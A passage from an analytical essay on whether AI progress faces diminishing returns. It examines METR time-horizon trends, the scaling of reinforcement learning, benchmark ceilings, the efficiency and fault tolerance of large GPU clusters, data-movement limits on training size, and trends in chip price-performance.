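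The fit isn't perfect, since the line levels off for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta didn't train the larger Llama models on more data, and correcting for this improves the fit. A curve that allows returns to diminish further fits slightly better still. With that curve, the paper's modeled compute slowdown would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two. Thirty data points from two model families are too few to tell which curve is right.

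Frontier models have improved much faster than this exponent and the growth of compute would imply. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on a new set of tasks, some of them far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing this update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months.

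If the length of tasks doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year. At an exponent of 0.454, fivefold annual growth in training compute would only double it each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute alone explains about a third of the progress. To explain all of it, compute would have had to grow about 160-fold a year. The one-third estimate is close to the 40% from the ECI comparison, but both rely on Llama 3.1, a family that predates reasoning models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

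The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

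Estimates of the level of time horizons became especially uncertain as models failed fewer of the test tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason the longer tasks in the November update matter.

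Some of those tasks call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own work. Naam extrapolates from the ECI to METR's scale and gets a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models of 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure, and some critics doubt that the ECI is the right basis for the extrapolation.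 But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

A lower time horizon wouldn't by itself change the return to compute, because the exponent describes growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the exponent of 0.454 estimated from benchmarks is too high for the work that companies would pay for.

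### Does reinforcement learning scale worse?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Reasoning models learned to write long chains of reasoning this way. A developer can use more compute for this stage of training, or use more at inference by letting the finished model think for longer.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute, using charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. On a test of competition mathematics, 100 times the inference compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A longer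 chart covering o1 to o3 supports this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold. If one converts the percentages to log-odds, which corrects for the way scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is still about twice as large for inference as for reinforcement learning.

To compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 100 times the pre-training compute is equivalent to about 1,000 times the inference compute. Matching that increase in inference takes about a million times the reinforcement learning compute, so a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The conversion from pre-training to inference is the weakest step, because one of the two estimates comes from AI systems that play board games. Ord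 presents the result as an educated guess.

Reinforcement learning at first gave large gains for little added cost because developers started with so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, using ten times as much raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training cost. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages already cost the same for Grok 4 in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected that developers might manage another increase of 10 or 100 times, after which scaling reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap.

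Some early evidence fitted this view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt observed in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had brought no very large jumps in ability. But progress had sped up. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* offers a more systematic test, with experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute grew, and the experiments compared how different training recipes change both the curve's ceiling and how quickly performance approaches it. The results partly support Ord, because returns near the ceiling are even worse than a straight line on a logarithmic chart would suggest. But the ceiling depends on the recipe, so it isn't a limit on reinforcement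 learning in general, and Ord's straight lines come from one company's recipes on one kind of test.

The results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with an approaching end. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose from 153 in November 2025, when Ord was writing, to 162 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. No model beat that record before September, but an earlier record had stood about as long. The rise doesn't directly refute Ord, since much of it may have come from longer reasoning, which Ord expected to keep improving models at a growing cost per answer.

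A more direct test is to remove the written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had the model answer without a chain of thought and put its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. A model that gained only from thinking longer would not have improved so much on this test. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from pre-training or reinforcement learning. If it came from pre-training, Ord's comparison between the two could be right while the broader worry, that developers are losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, is wrong.

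### Plateaus on tests with a maximum score

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against training compute and fits an S-shaped curve. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points around 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 around 10²⁶, and less than one beyond 10²⁷. Shukla treats 90% as a rough mark of human-level general intelligence, concludes that scale alone is no longer the way to reach it, and predicts that the next generation of models will be only marginally better at a drastically higher cost.

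Shukla anchors the curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude 4.1's training compute. Shukla also takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in their formula it is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15, well outside Shukla's uncertainty range. Several other types of curve gave similar results at high compute, but the ones Shukla names all level off by design.

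The deeper difficulty is that a score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten, whatever happens to the ability behind it. The mathematics index in Epoch AI's study of acceleration shows why. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

where s describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Set s to 1 and let ability rise one unit at a time from the point where the model gets half the questions right. Its score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 although ability grows at a constant rate.

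Shukla's numbers fit this pattern. The gain in points shrinks by a factor of about 3.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. Near the top of such a curve, a steady rise of 1.3 units of ability per tenfold increase would produce the same shrinkage. The flattening is therefore consistent both with a model that has stopped improving and with one that is improving as fast as ever but has few questions left to get right.

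For the same reason, late-2026 scores on MMLU-Pro can't settle the matter. Scores between 90% and 95% would fit Shukla's forecast and steady growth in ability equally well. Training Grok 4 already took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times the compute at which the curve reaches 95%.

Measures that leave more room for higher scores contradict the forecast of marginal improvement. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 5 scored 162 in July 2026, a larger gain than the best non-reasoning models made between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Shukla's narrower claim, that scale alone yields less and less, is harder to test this way because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also contributed to the gain. Shukla expected progress to continue through better post-training and more time for models to think.

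## Does each added chip contribute less to a training run?

Developers pay for chips, and a chip adds to training compute only while it is calculating. In a large cluster, every chip spends some time waiting for data from other chips or for the cluster to recover from a fault. In two published measurements, doubling the number of chips made training about 1.8 and 1.9 times as fast. Faults can cause a much larger loss of speed in clusters of around 100,000 chips, depending on how the software handles them.

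### How chips share the work

The software adjusts a model's parameters in a long series of steps, each using a batch of text that may contain millions of tokens. In each step, a forward pass through the model's layers produces predictions, and a backward pass works out the changes to the parameters, called gradients. The steps must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

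A single chip can't train a large model. The parameters of Meta's Llama 3 405B fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the H100 GPUs that Meta used have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even with enough memory, one GPU running at 400 trillion operations per second would have needed about 3,000 years to finish the training run.

Developers therefore divide the work, usually in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of the step, the groups add up their gradients and each receives the total, so that every copy makes the same update. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce.

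Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across chips. If one number in the result is a sum of 16,000 products and eight chips share the work, each chip adds up 2,000 of them. The chips then have to combine their partial sums before the computation can continue. They do this in every layer of every training step, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where connections are fastest.

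In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips handles a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. This moves little data, but the later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Developers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, give the idle share for a simple pipeline with p stages and m pieces as

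(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages, the chips would be idle 94% of the time with a single piece and 19% of the time with 64 pieces. A newer schedule postpones part of the backward pass to fill the gaps and can eliminate the idle time, but it needs more memory.

Meta combined all three methods for Llama 3 405B. Eight GPUs shared the multiplications in each layer, 16 such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines processed different parts of the batch, for a total of 16,384 GPUs.

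### Why waiting grows with the cluster

A chip can send one set of results while it calculates the next, so chips wait only when exchanging data takes longer than the calculation running alongside it. This happens more often in larger clusters.

Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, a framework for estimating the performance of AI hardware, gives the time for an all-reduce as

2 × (N − 1)/N × S/B + 2(N − 1)α

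Suppose the chips exchange one gigabyte over links that carry 50 gigabytes per second, with a delay of 10 microseconds per message. Sending the data takes 38 milliseconds with 16 chips and only 40 with 10,000, but the accumulated delays grow from 0.3 milliseconds to 200 milliseconds.

The formula describes chips that pass data around a ring, each to its neighbour. Other patterns need far fewer rounds. If each chip sends data twice as far in each round as in the last, data from one chip can reach 10,000 others in 14 rounds. How quickly waiting time grows therefore depends partly on the software.

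Chips also wait because they don't all finish at the same moment. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) explains that the slowest participant sets the pace of each step, so a small delay on one chip leaves all the others idle. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a short delay in any step. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have a delay in about 1% of its steps, and a cluster of 100,000 in about 63%. Once nearly every step has a delay, adding more chips causes little further loss unless the delays also get longer.

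### How much speed do more chips add?

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured how much less each GPU contributes as a cluster grows, using up to 2,048 H100s. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and gave each GPU the same amount of text regardless of cluster size. To save memory, each GPU stored only a slice of the model and fetched the rest from other GPUs when needed. Up to about 128 GPUs, the GPUs could fetch this data while they calculated. In larger clusters, they increasingly had to wait for it.

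Throughput per GPU fell by 37% as the number of GPUs rose from 128 to 2,048, so 16 times the chips gave about 10 times the speed. If speed grows as a power of the number of chips, the exponent is ln 10 / ln 16, or about 0.83. Economists call this exponent an elasticity, meaning that 1% more chips gives about 0.83% more speed. Doubling the number of chips multiplies speed by 1.78, and doubling the speed takes 2.3 times as many chips.

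An added chip contributes less than the average chip because it also makes the others wait longer. At an elasticity of 0.83, the last chip added to the 2,048-GPU cluster added about half as much speed as the average chip in the 128-GPU cluster.

Waiting chips also use nearly as much electricity as working ones. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

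The loss is large but not exponential. It lowers the exponent that relates gains to spending, but each further doubling is no harder than the last. For example, if compute grows as the number of chips to the power 0.83, Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.454 for task length falls to 0.38. Ten times the chips would then multiply task length by 2.4 instead of 2.8.

The 0.83 figure probably overstates the loss in a well-designed run. A 7-billion-parameter model is very small for 2,048 GPUs, and the experiment used no tensor or pipeline parallelism. When Fernandez and colleagues added tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs, throughput rose by 53%. If both experiments started from the same baseline, which isn't clear, that would bring the speed per GPU back to about 96% of its level at 128 GPUs.

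The loss is greater when a developer uses more chips to finish the same work sooner. In another experiment, the batch stayed at 32 passages while the cluster grew from 2 servers to 32. Utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieved, fell from 40% to less than 15%, so using sixteen times as many chips made training less than six times as fast. The batch was tiny compared with those used to train leading models, so each chip had very little to do as the cluster grew.

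Llama 3 405B is a more realistic case. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, and the speed of each GPU fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second. Training therefore became about 1.86 times as fast, an elasticity of 0.90. Meta's rounded utilisation figures, 43% and 41%, suggest a slightly smaller loss.

Meta has since kept GPUs equally busy in a much larger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 450 trillion operations per second per GPU in a short test on 98,000 H100s. The model was a different one, with several trillion parameters, so the comparison with Llama 3 doesn't isolate the effect of cluster size. But the test shows that chips in a cluster six times as large needn't run more slowly when nothing is failing.

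Faster chips make waiting harder to avoid. When Fernandez and colleagues replaced A100 GPUs with newer H100s, utilisation fell from 60% to 41%. The H100 calculates more than three times as fast, but its memory and its links within the server are only about 50% faster. Even so, each H100 did about twice as much work as the A100 it replaced. Utilisation can therefore fall while each chip does much more work, and returns to spending depend on how much more the new chip costs.

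### Connecting 100,000 chips

A cluster of this size doesn't fit in one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network that Meta built for Llama 4, which joins several nearby buildings. A message takes 7 times as long to travel between racks in the same zone of a building as it does within a rack, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings.

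Developers can arrange the work so that few calculations depend on the slow links. They keep tensor parallelism within a server or a small group of servers and use data parallelism, which tolerates more delay, across buildings. Meta also increased the capacity of the links between zones, from a seventh of the traffic that the chips could generate at full speed for Llama 3 to more than a third for Llama 4.

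Standard communication software caused further delays. It copied data into a temporary buffer before sending it and again on arrival, which used some of the GPU's processing capacity. Meta's replacement, NCCLX, sends data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. It also replaces some ring exchanges with patterns that need fewer rounds. These and other changes shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

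The saving at start-up was larger. Before training begins, software has to locate the chips and set up communication between them. The standard software took more than four minutes to do this on 96,000 GPUs, and Si and colleagues made it up to 11 times faster. Some of the work had grown with the square of the number of chips, so ten times the chips meant a hundred times the work. Meta's engineers rewrote these parts so that the work grows only in proportion to the number of chips, which means the change saves more time on larger clusters.

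The 11-fold gain applies only to setting up the main communication group, and a run needs many others. According to Salpekar and colleagues, opening all the connections with Meta's customised software took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Connecting six times as many chips still took about 12 times as long. A delay of three minutes hardly matters if it happens once, but a large cluster has to restart often.

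### Failures and checkpoints

During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The individual parts were quite reliable, since the run used 16,384 GPUs and averaged one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, including faults in the servers and network around it.

If chips fail independently, doubling the size of a cluster halves the average time between failures. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption every 30 minutes.

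To avoid starting again from the beginning, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else it needs to resume training. Suppose training pauses for δ minutes during each save, and the software saves after every T minutes of training. Saving then takes about δ/T of the time. If failures come every M minutes, each one destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another T/(2M). The total share of time lost is about

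δ/T + T/(2M)

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely wastes work when something fails. The loss is smallest when T = √(2δM), and putting this back into the formula gives

lost share ≈ √(2δ/M)

The results for Llama 3's failure rate are:

| GPUs | Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
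| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 7% |

The share of time a cluster loses grows with the square root of its number of chips, so a cluster four times as large loses twice the share. If saving checkpoints also becomes four times as fast, the share stays the same.

Saving a checkpoint in a few seconds looks achievable. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to under 10 seconds on models with up to 40 billion parameters. It uses the memory of each server and its neighbours to store small, frequent records of changes, and copies full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. Leading models are much larger, but each server has to save only its own share, so the time needn't grow in proportion to the model.

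Failure rates can also fall. Meta later ran a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as it used for Llama 3, and had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 calculated from the Llama 3 figures. Faulty GPU processors caused 7% of the interruptions, down from 30% for Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues attribute this drop to earlier work on specific faults and faster removal of malfunctioning GPUs. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, compared with a little over 90% for Llama 3.

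Some faults still took a lot of human effort. Wrong or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced these to seven servers, in investigations that took from hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values.

### When restarting takes longer than training

The checkpoint formula leaves out restart time. This matters little at 16,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart took up to 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten it. Each restart involved replacing the failed GPU, reopening the cluster's connections, loading the checkpoint and running a first step that took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

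The estimated time between failures is 18 minutes. If every chip stops for 10 of those minutes, 8 remain for training, or 44% of the time. This slightly overstates the useful training time because it doesn't subtract the work lost since the last checkpoint.

On these figures, adding GPUs beyond 90,000 would reduce the total useful work. Doubling the cluster halves the time between failures, so useful work is proportional to N × (1 − N/180,000), where N is the number of GPUs. This assumes that GPUs also fail during restarts and that each failure causes a full delay of its own. If GPUs failed only while training, total work would keep rising, but a GPU added to a cluster of 100,000 would contribute only about 40% as much as one that never stopped. Under either assumption, this is the strongest case for full cancellation in the evidence on clusters, and it depends on every GPU stopping whenever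 one fails.

Meta's solution was to stop only part of the cluster. In the test on 98,000 GPUs, the engineers divided the GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 each, spread over four buildings. Each replica held a complete copy of the model. When the engineers deliberately shut down one replica, the other 11 paused briefly and then continued without it. A returning replica copies the current model from a healthy one and contributes gradients of zero in the step where it rejoins, so all the copies end the step with the same parameters.

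Salpekar and colleagues calculate that each failure would stop the whole cluster for 3 minutes and leave it at eleven-twelfths of its capacity for another 7. That raises the useful share from 44% to 80%. By the same calculation, output peaks at about 250,000 GPUs instead of 90,000.

The 80% is an estimate, not a measurement from a long run, and it assumes shorter stalls than those in the single short test. In that test, detecting the failure and resuming took about 3 minutes, and the replica's return took another 100 seconds, for a total of nearly 5 minutes. The estimate seems to exclude time lost to a software bug and to a delay in a system that smooths changes in power use. The engineers had found remedies for both but hadn't yet repeated the test. With the measured stalls, the useful share would be about 72%.

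The failure rate is also uncertain. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes, and the paper doesn't explain why it uses 18. The choice makes a large difference:

| Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs | Useful time if all chips restart | Useful time if one replica restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Salpekar and colleagues' figure) | 44% | 80% |
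| 30 minutes (Llama 3's rate) | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes (rate of the 32,000-GPU job) | 80% | 93% |

Training with some replicas missing might also produce a worse model, since each step then uses less data. To test this, Salpekar and colleagues trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed replicas. In the harshest test, they removed three replicas at once for thousands of steps. The loss fluctuated more for a while but returned to the level of an undisturbed run. Nobody has repeated the comparison at full scale, which would require two very expensive runs.

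Developers can separate the groups further. In the simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo described earlier, sixteen semi-independent groups kept even 2.4 million chips busy most of the time. If that design works as well in practice, failures need not stop clusters from growing well beyond their present size.

### How large can a run become?

Even a cluster that never failed would eventually be limited by how fast it could move data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled three-month training runs and searched for the fastest way to divide each one among idealised GPUs. For H100s, they found that utilisation begins to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run can't finish in three months, however many chips it uses.

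Utilisation falls because dividing the work more finely leaves less calculation for each byte a chip moves. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiplications and moves about 3n² numbers, so the chip does about n/3 multiplications for each number it moves. Halving n halves that ratio. At 8-bit precision, an H100 needs matrices with about 900 rows to stay busy, and with smaller ones it spends part of its time waiting for its own memory. The same problem arises with the links between chips.

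Adding chips still speeds up training at this stage. In the model, utilisation is typically inversely proportional to the fourth root or cube root of the number of chips, so total speed grows as the number of chips to the power of three-quarters or two-thirds. Ten times the chips give about five times the speed. The threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP marks only the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

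The upper limit comes from delays that adding chips cannot remove. Suppose a model has 100 blocks of layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Every update then needs 400 operations, one after another. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time for chips to communicate, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore make at most about 2.2 billion updates.

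With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on at most 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At this limit, the elasticity is zero, so doubling the cluster would not shorten the run.

Several of these assumptions could change. The limit rises with the square of the batch size and of the time allowed, so doubling the time to six months would allow a run four times as large. Cutting delays by some factor also raises the limit by the square of that factor, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think delays could fall by at most a factor of ten or so without very different technology. Wider models with fewer layers would raise the limit too, because they need fewer sequential operations, but it isn't clear how far developers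 can change a model's shape without making it worse.

Batch size is probably the greatest uncertainty. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, but beyond a critical batch size the extra accuracy hardly improves the update. This critical size grows as models get better, and the main estimate assumes that it grows as training compute to the power of one-sixth. Results from the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggest a power of about one-third, in which case utilisation would fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP rather than 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic, but the limit can't be forecast precisely if changing one exponent moves it by five orders of magnitude.

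If every H100 in the cluster could communicate as fast as those within a server, with no other improvement, utilisation would hold steady for training runs of up to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If delays were also ten times shorter, it would hold steady up to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's mid-2026 list, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the amount at which utilisation should start to fall. The gap is wider if about half of that compute went into reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggested, because the utilisation model describes only pre-training. Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs showed no unusual drop in utilisation, which fits the prediction, since three months at that speed would use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, also below that threshold. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's size, they would reach the threshold in a little over two years and the upper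 limit in between six and seven.

Failures would become a problem before data movement does, and the model of data movement does not include them. A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need almost 6 million H100s at the speed Meta achieved, and at Llama 3's failure rate, a failure would interrupt training every 32 seconds. Faster chips would leave fewer parts that can fail, but they are harder to keep supplied with data.

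Developers could also run out of money before the physical limits take effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

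## Is computing power itself becoming more expensive to supply?

The cost of a training run is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each one. The largest runs cost 3.5 times as much each year as the year before, because the number of operations has grown much faster than their price has fallen. The price of an operation on newly bought chips fell by about a third each year between 2023 and 2025. But chips became more expensive to rent in 2026 because AI companies wanted more of them than suppliers could install.

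### The price of an operation and the bill for a run

Epoch AI's growth rates, as of November 2026, can be used to separate the effect of higher spending from that of cheaper computing. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys, grows 49% a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2, which is close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth and better price-performance for a quarter. With a fixed budget, a developer would have had to wait four years for chips to become cheap enough to provide a fivefold increase in compute.

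The match is partly coincidence. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, and Epoch AI doesn't state a period for the cost trend. Price-performance also uses the chips' peak speed, so it doesn't account for the time they spend waiting in a large cluster.

To calculate the 49%, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Because the average combines a slow period with a fast one, it is a poor guide to next year.

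### What the money pays for

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, AI chips for 23% to 32%, other server parts for 15% to 22%, the network between servers for 9% to 13%, and energy for 2% to 6%. These shares are for models trained by 2023, when the largest training runs were far smaller than they are now.

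The 2026 figures cover whole data centers, whatever work they do, and exclude researchers' pay. As noted earlier, a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of computing costs about $8.5 billion a year. This includes the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment and buildings, a return for investors, and operating costs. Epoch AI assumes that servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, electricity would cost about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, so doubling the power price would make computing only 7% more expensive.

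The equipment's lifespan matters far more. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Rapid progress in chips can therefore raise costs, because owners may have to replace working equipment that can't compete with newer models.

Memory now accounts for most of the cost of an AI chip's components. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share for logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13% to 14%. Memory's rising share doesn't necessarily mean that a gigabyte costs more, because newer chips also carry more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

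Components also make up only about a quarter of what buyers pay for AI chips. The four largest designers of AI chips spent $52 billion on components in 2025, while Epoch AI's sales data for that year add up to about $196 billion, though the two datasets don't cover exactly the same chips. If memory doubled in price and chipmakers passed on only the added cost, chips would cost about a sixth more. Such an increase is possible, since Digital Today reports that Epoch AI expected memory's share to rise further in 2026 if supply tightened.

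### Did GPUs stop improving in 2018?

In December 2025, Dettmers argued that GPU performance relative to cost had peaked around 2018, and that later generations improved only through features that chipmakers can add once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation), high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers considered these improvements nearly exhausted and expected one or perhaps two more years of scaling. In a debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers argued that physical constraints such as moving data to and from memory limit progress.

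Lower precision is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with usually lets it do about twice as many operations per second. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so there is little room to shorten numbers further.

Epoch AI's measure of price-performance corrects for this. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so any increase in the score must have another source. NVIDIA's main chips compare as follows, with each figure taken from late 2023 or from the chip's first quarter of sales after that:

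| Chip | Generation introduced | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.65 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.82 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.72 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.30 |

The A100 already had Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, but four years later the GB200 offered about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar, a gain of 28% a year. Performance per dollar therefore didn't peak in 2018. Dettmers's description better fits the step from the A100 to the H100, which raised performance per dollar by only 26% in two years.

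Much of the GB200's gain came from putting more silicon in each chip. Factories can print a single die only up to a certain size, and NVIDIA's earlier chips had nearly reached that limit. For Blackwell, NVIDIA joined two dies so that they work as one processor. Because logic dies make up a small part of the cost, a chipmaker can add silicon without raising the price in proportion. Joining two dies could count as a one-off feature, although chipmakers could in principle join more.

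The GB300's score is harder to interpret because Epoch AI doesn't state which number format it used. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that the B300, which belongs to the same generation, is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, instead of the usual two times. It does 14,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, which gives a score of 56,000, and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, which gives 36,000. Epoch AI says the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, which scores a little over 300, so only the 4-bit figure fits.

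If we count the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, the same calculation gives price-performance growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. That is probably the better figure for developers who don't train in 4-bit arithmetic. It also means Dettmers is right about some of the recent gain, but not most of it.

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid the problem by holding precision fixed. They found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year across 102 NVIDIA data center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. This average includes the jump from the introduction of Tensor Cores in 2017, so it can't show whether progress slowed afterwards.

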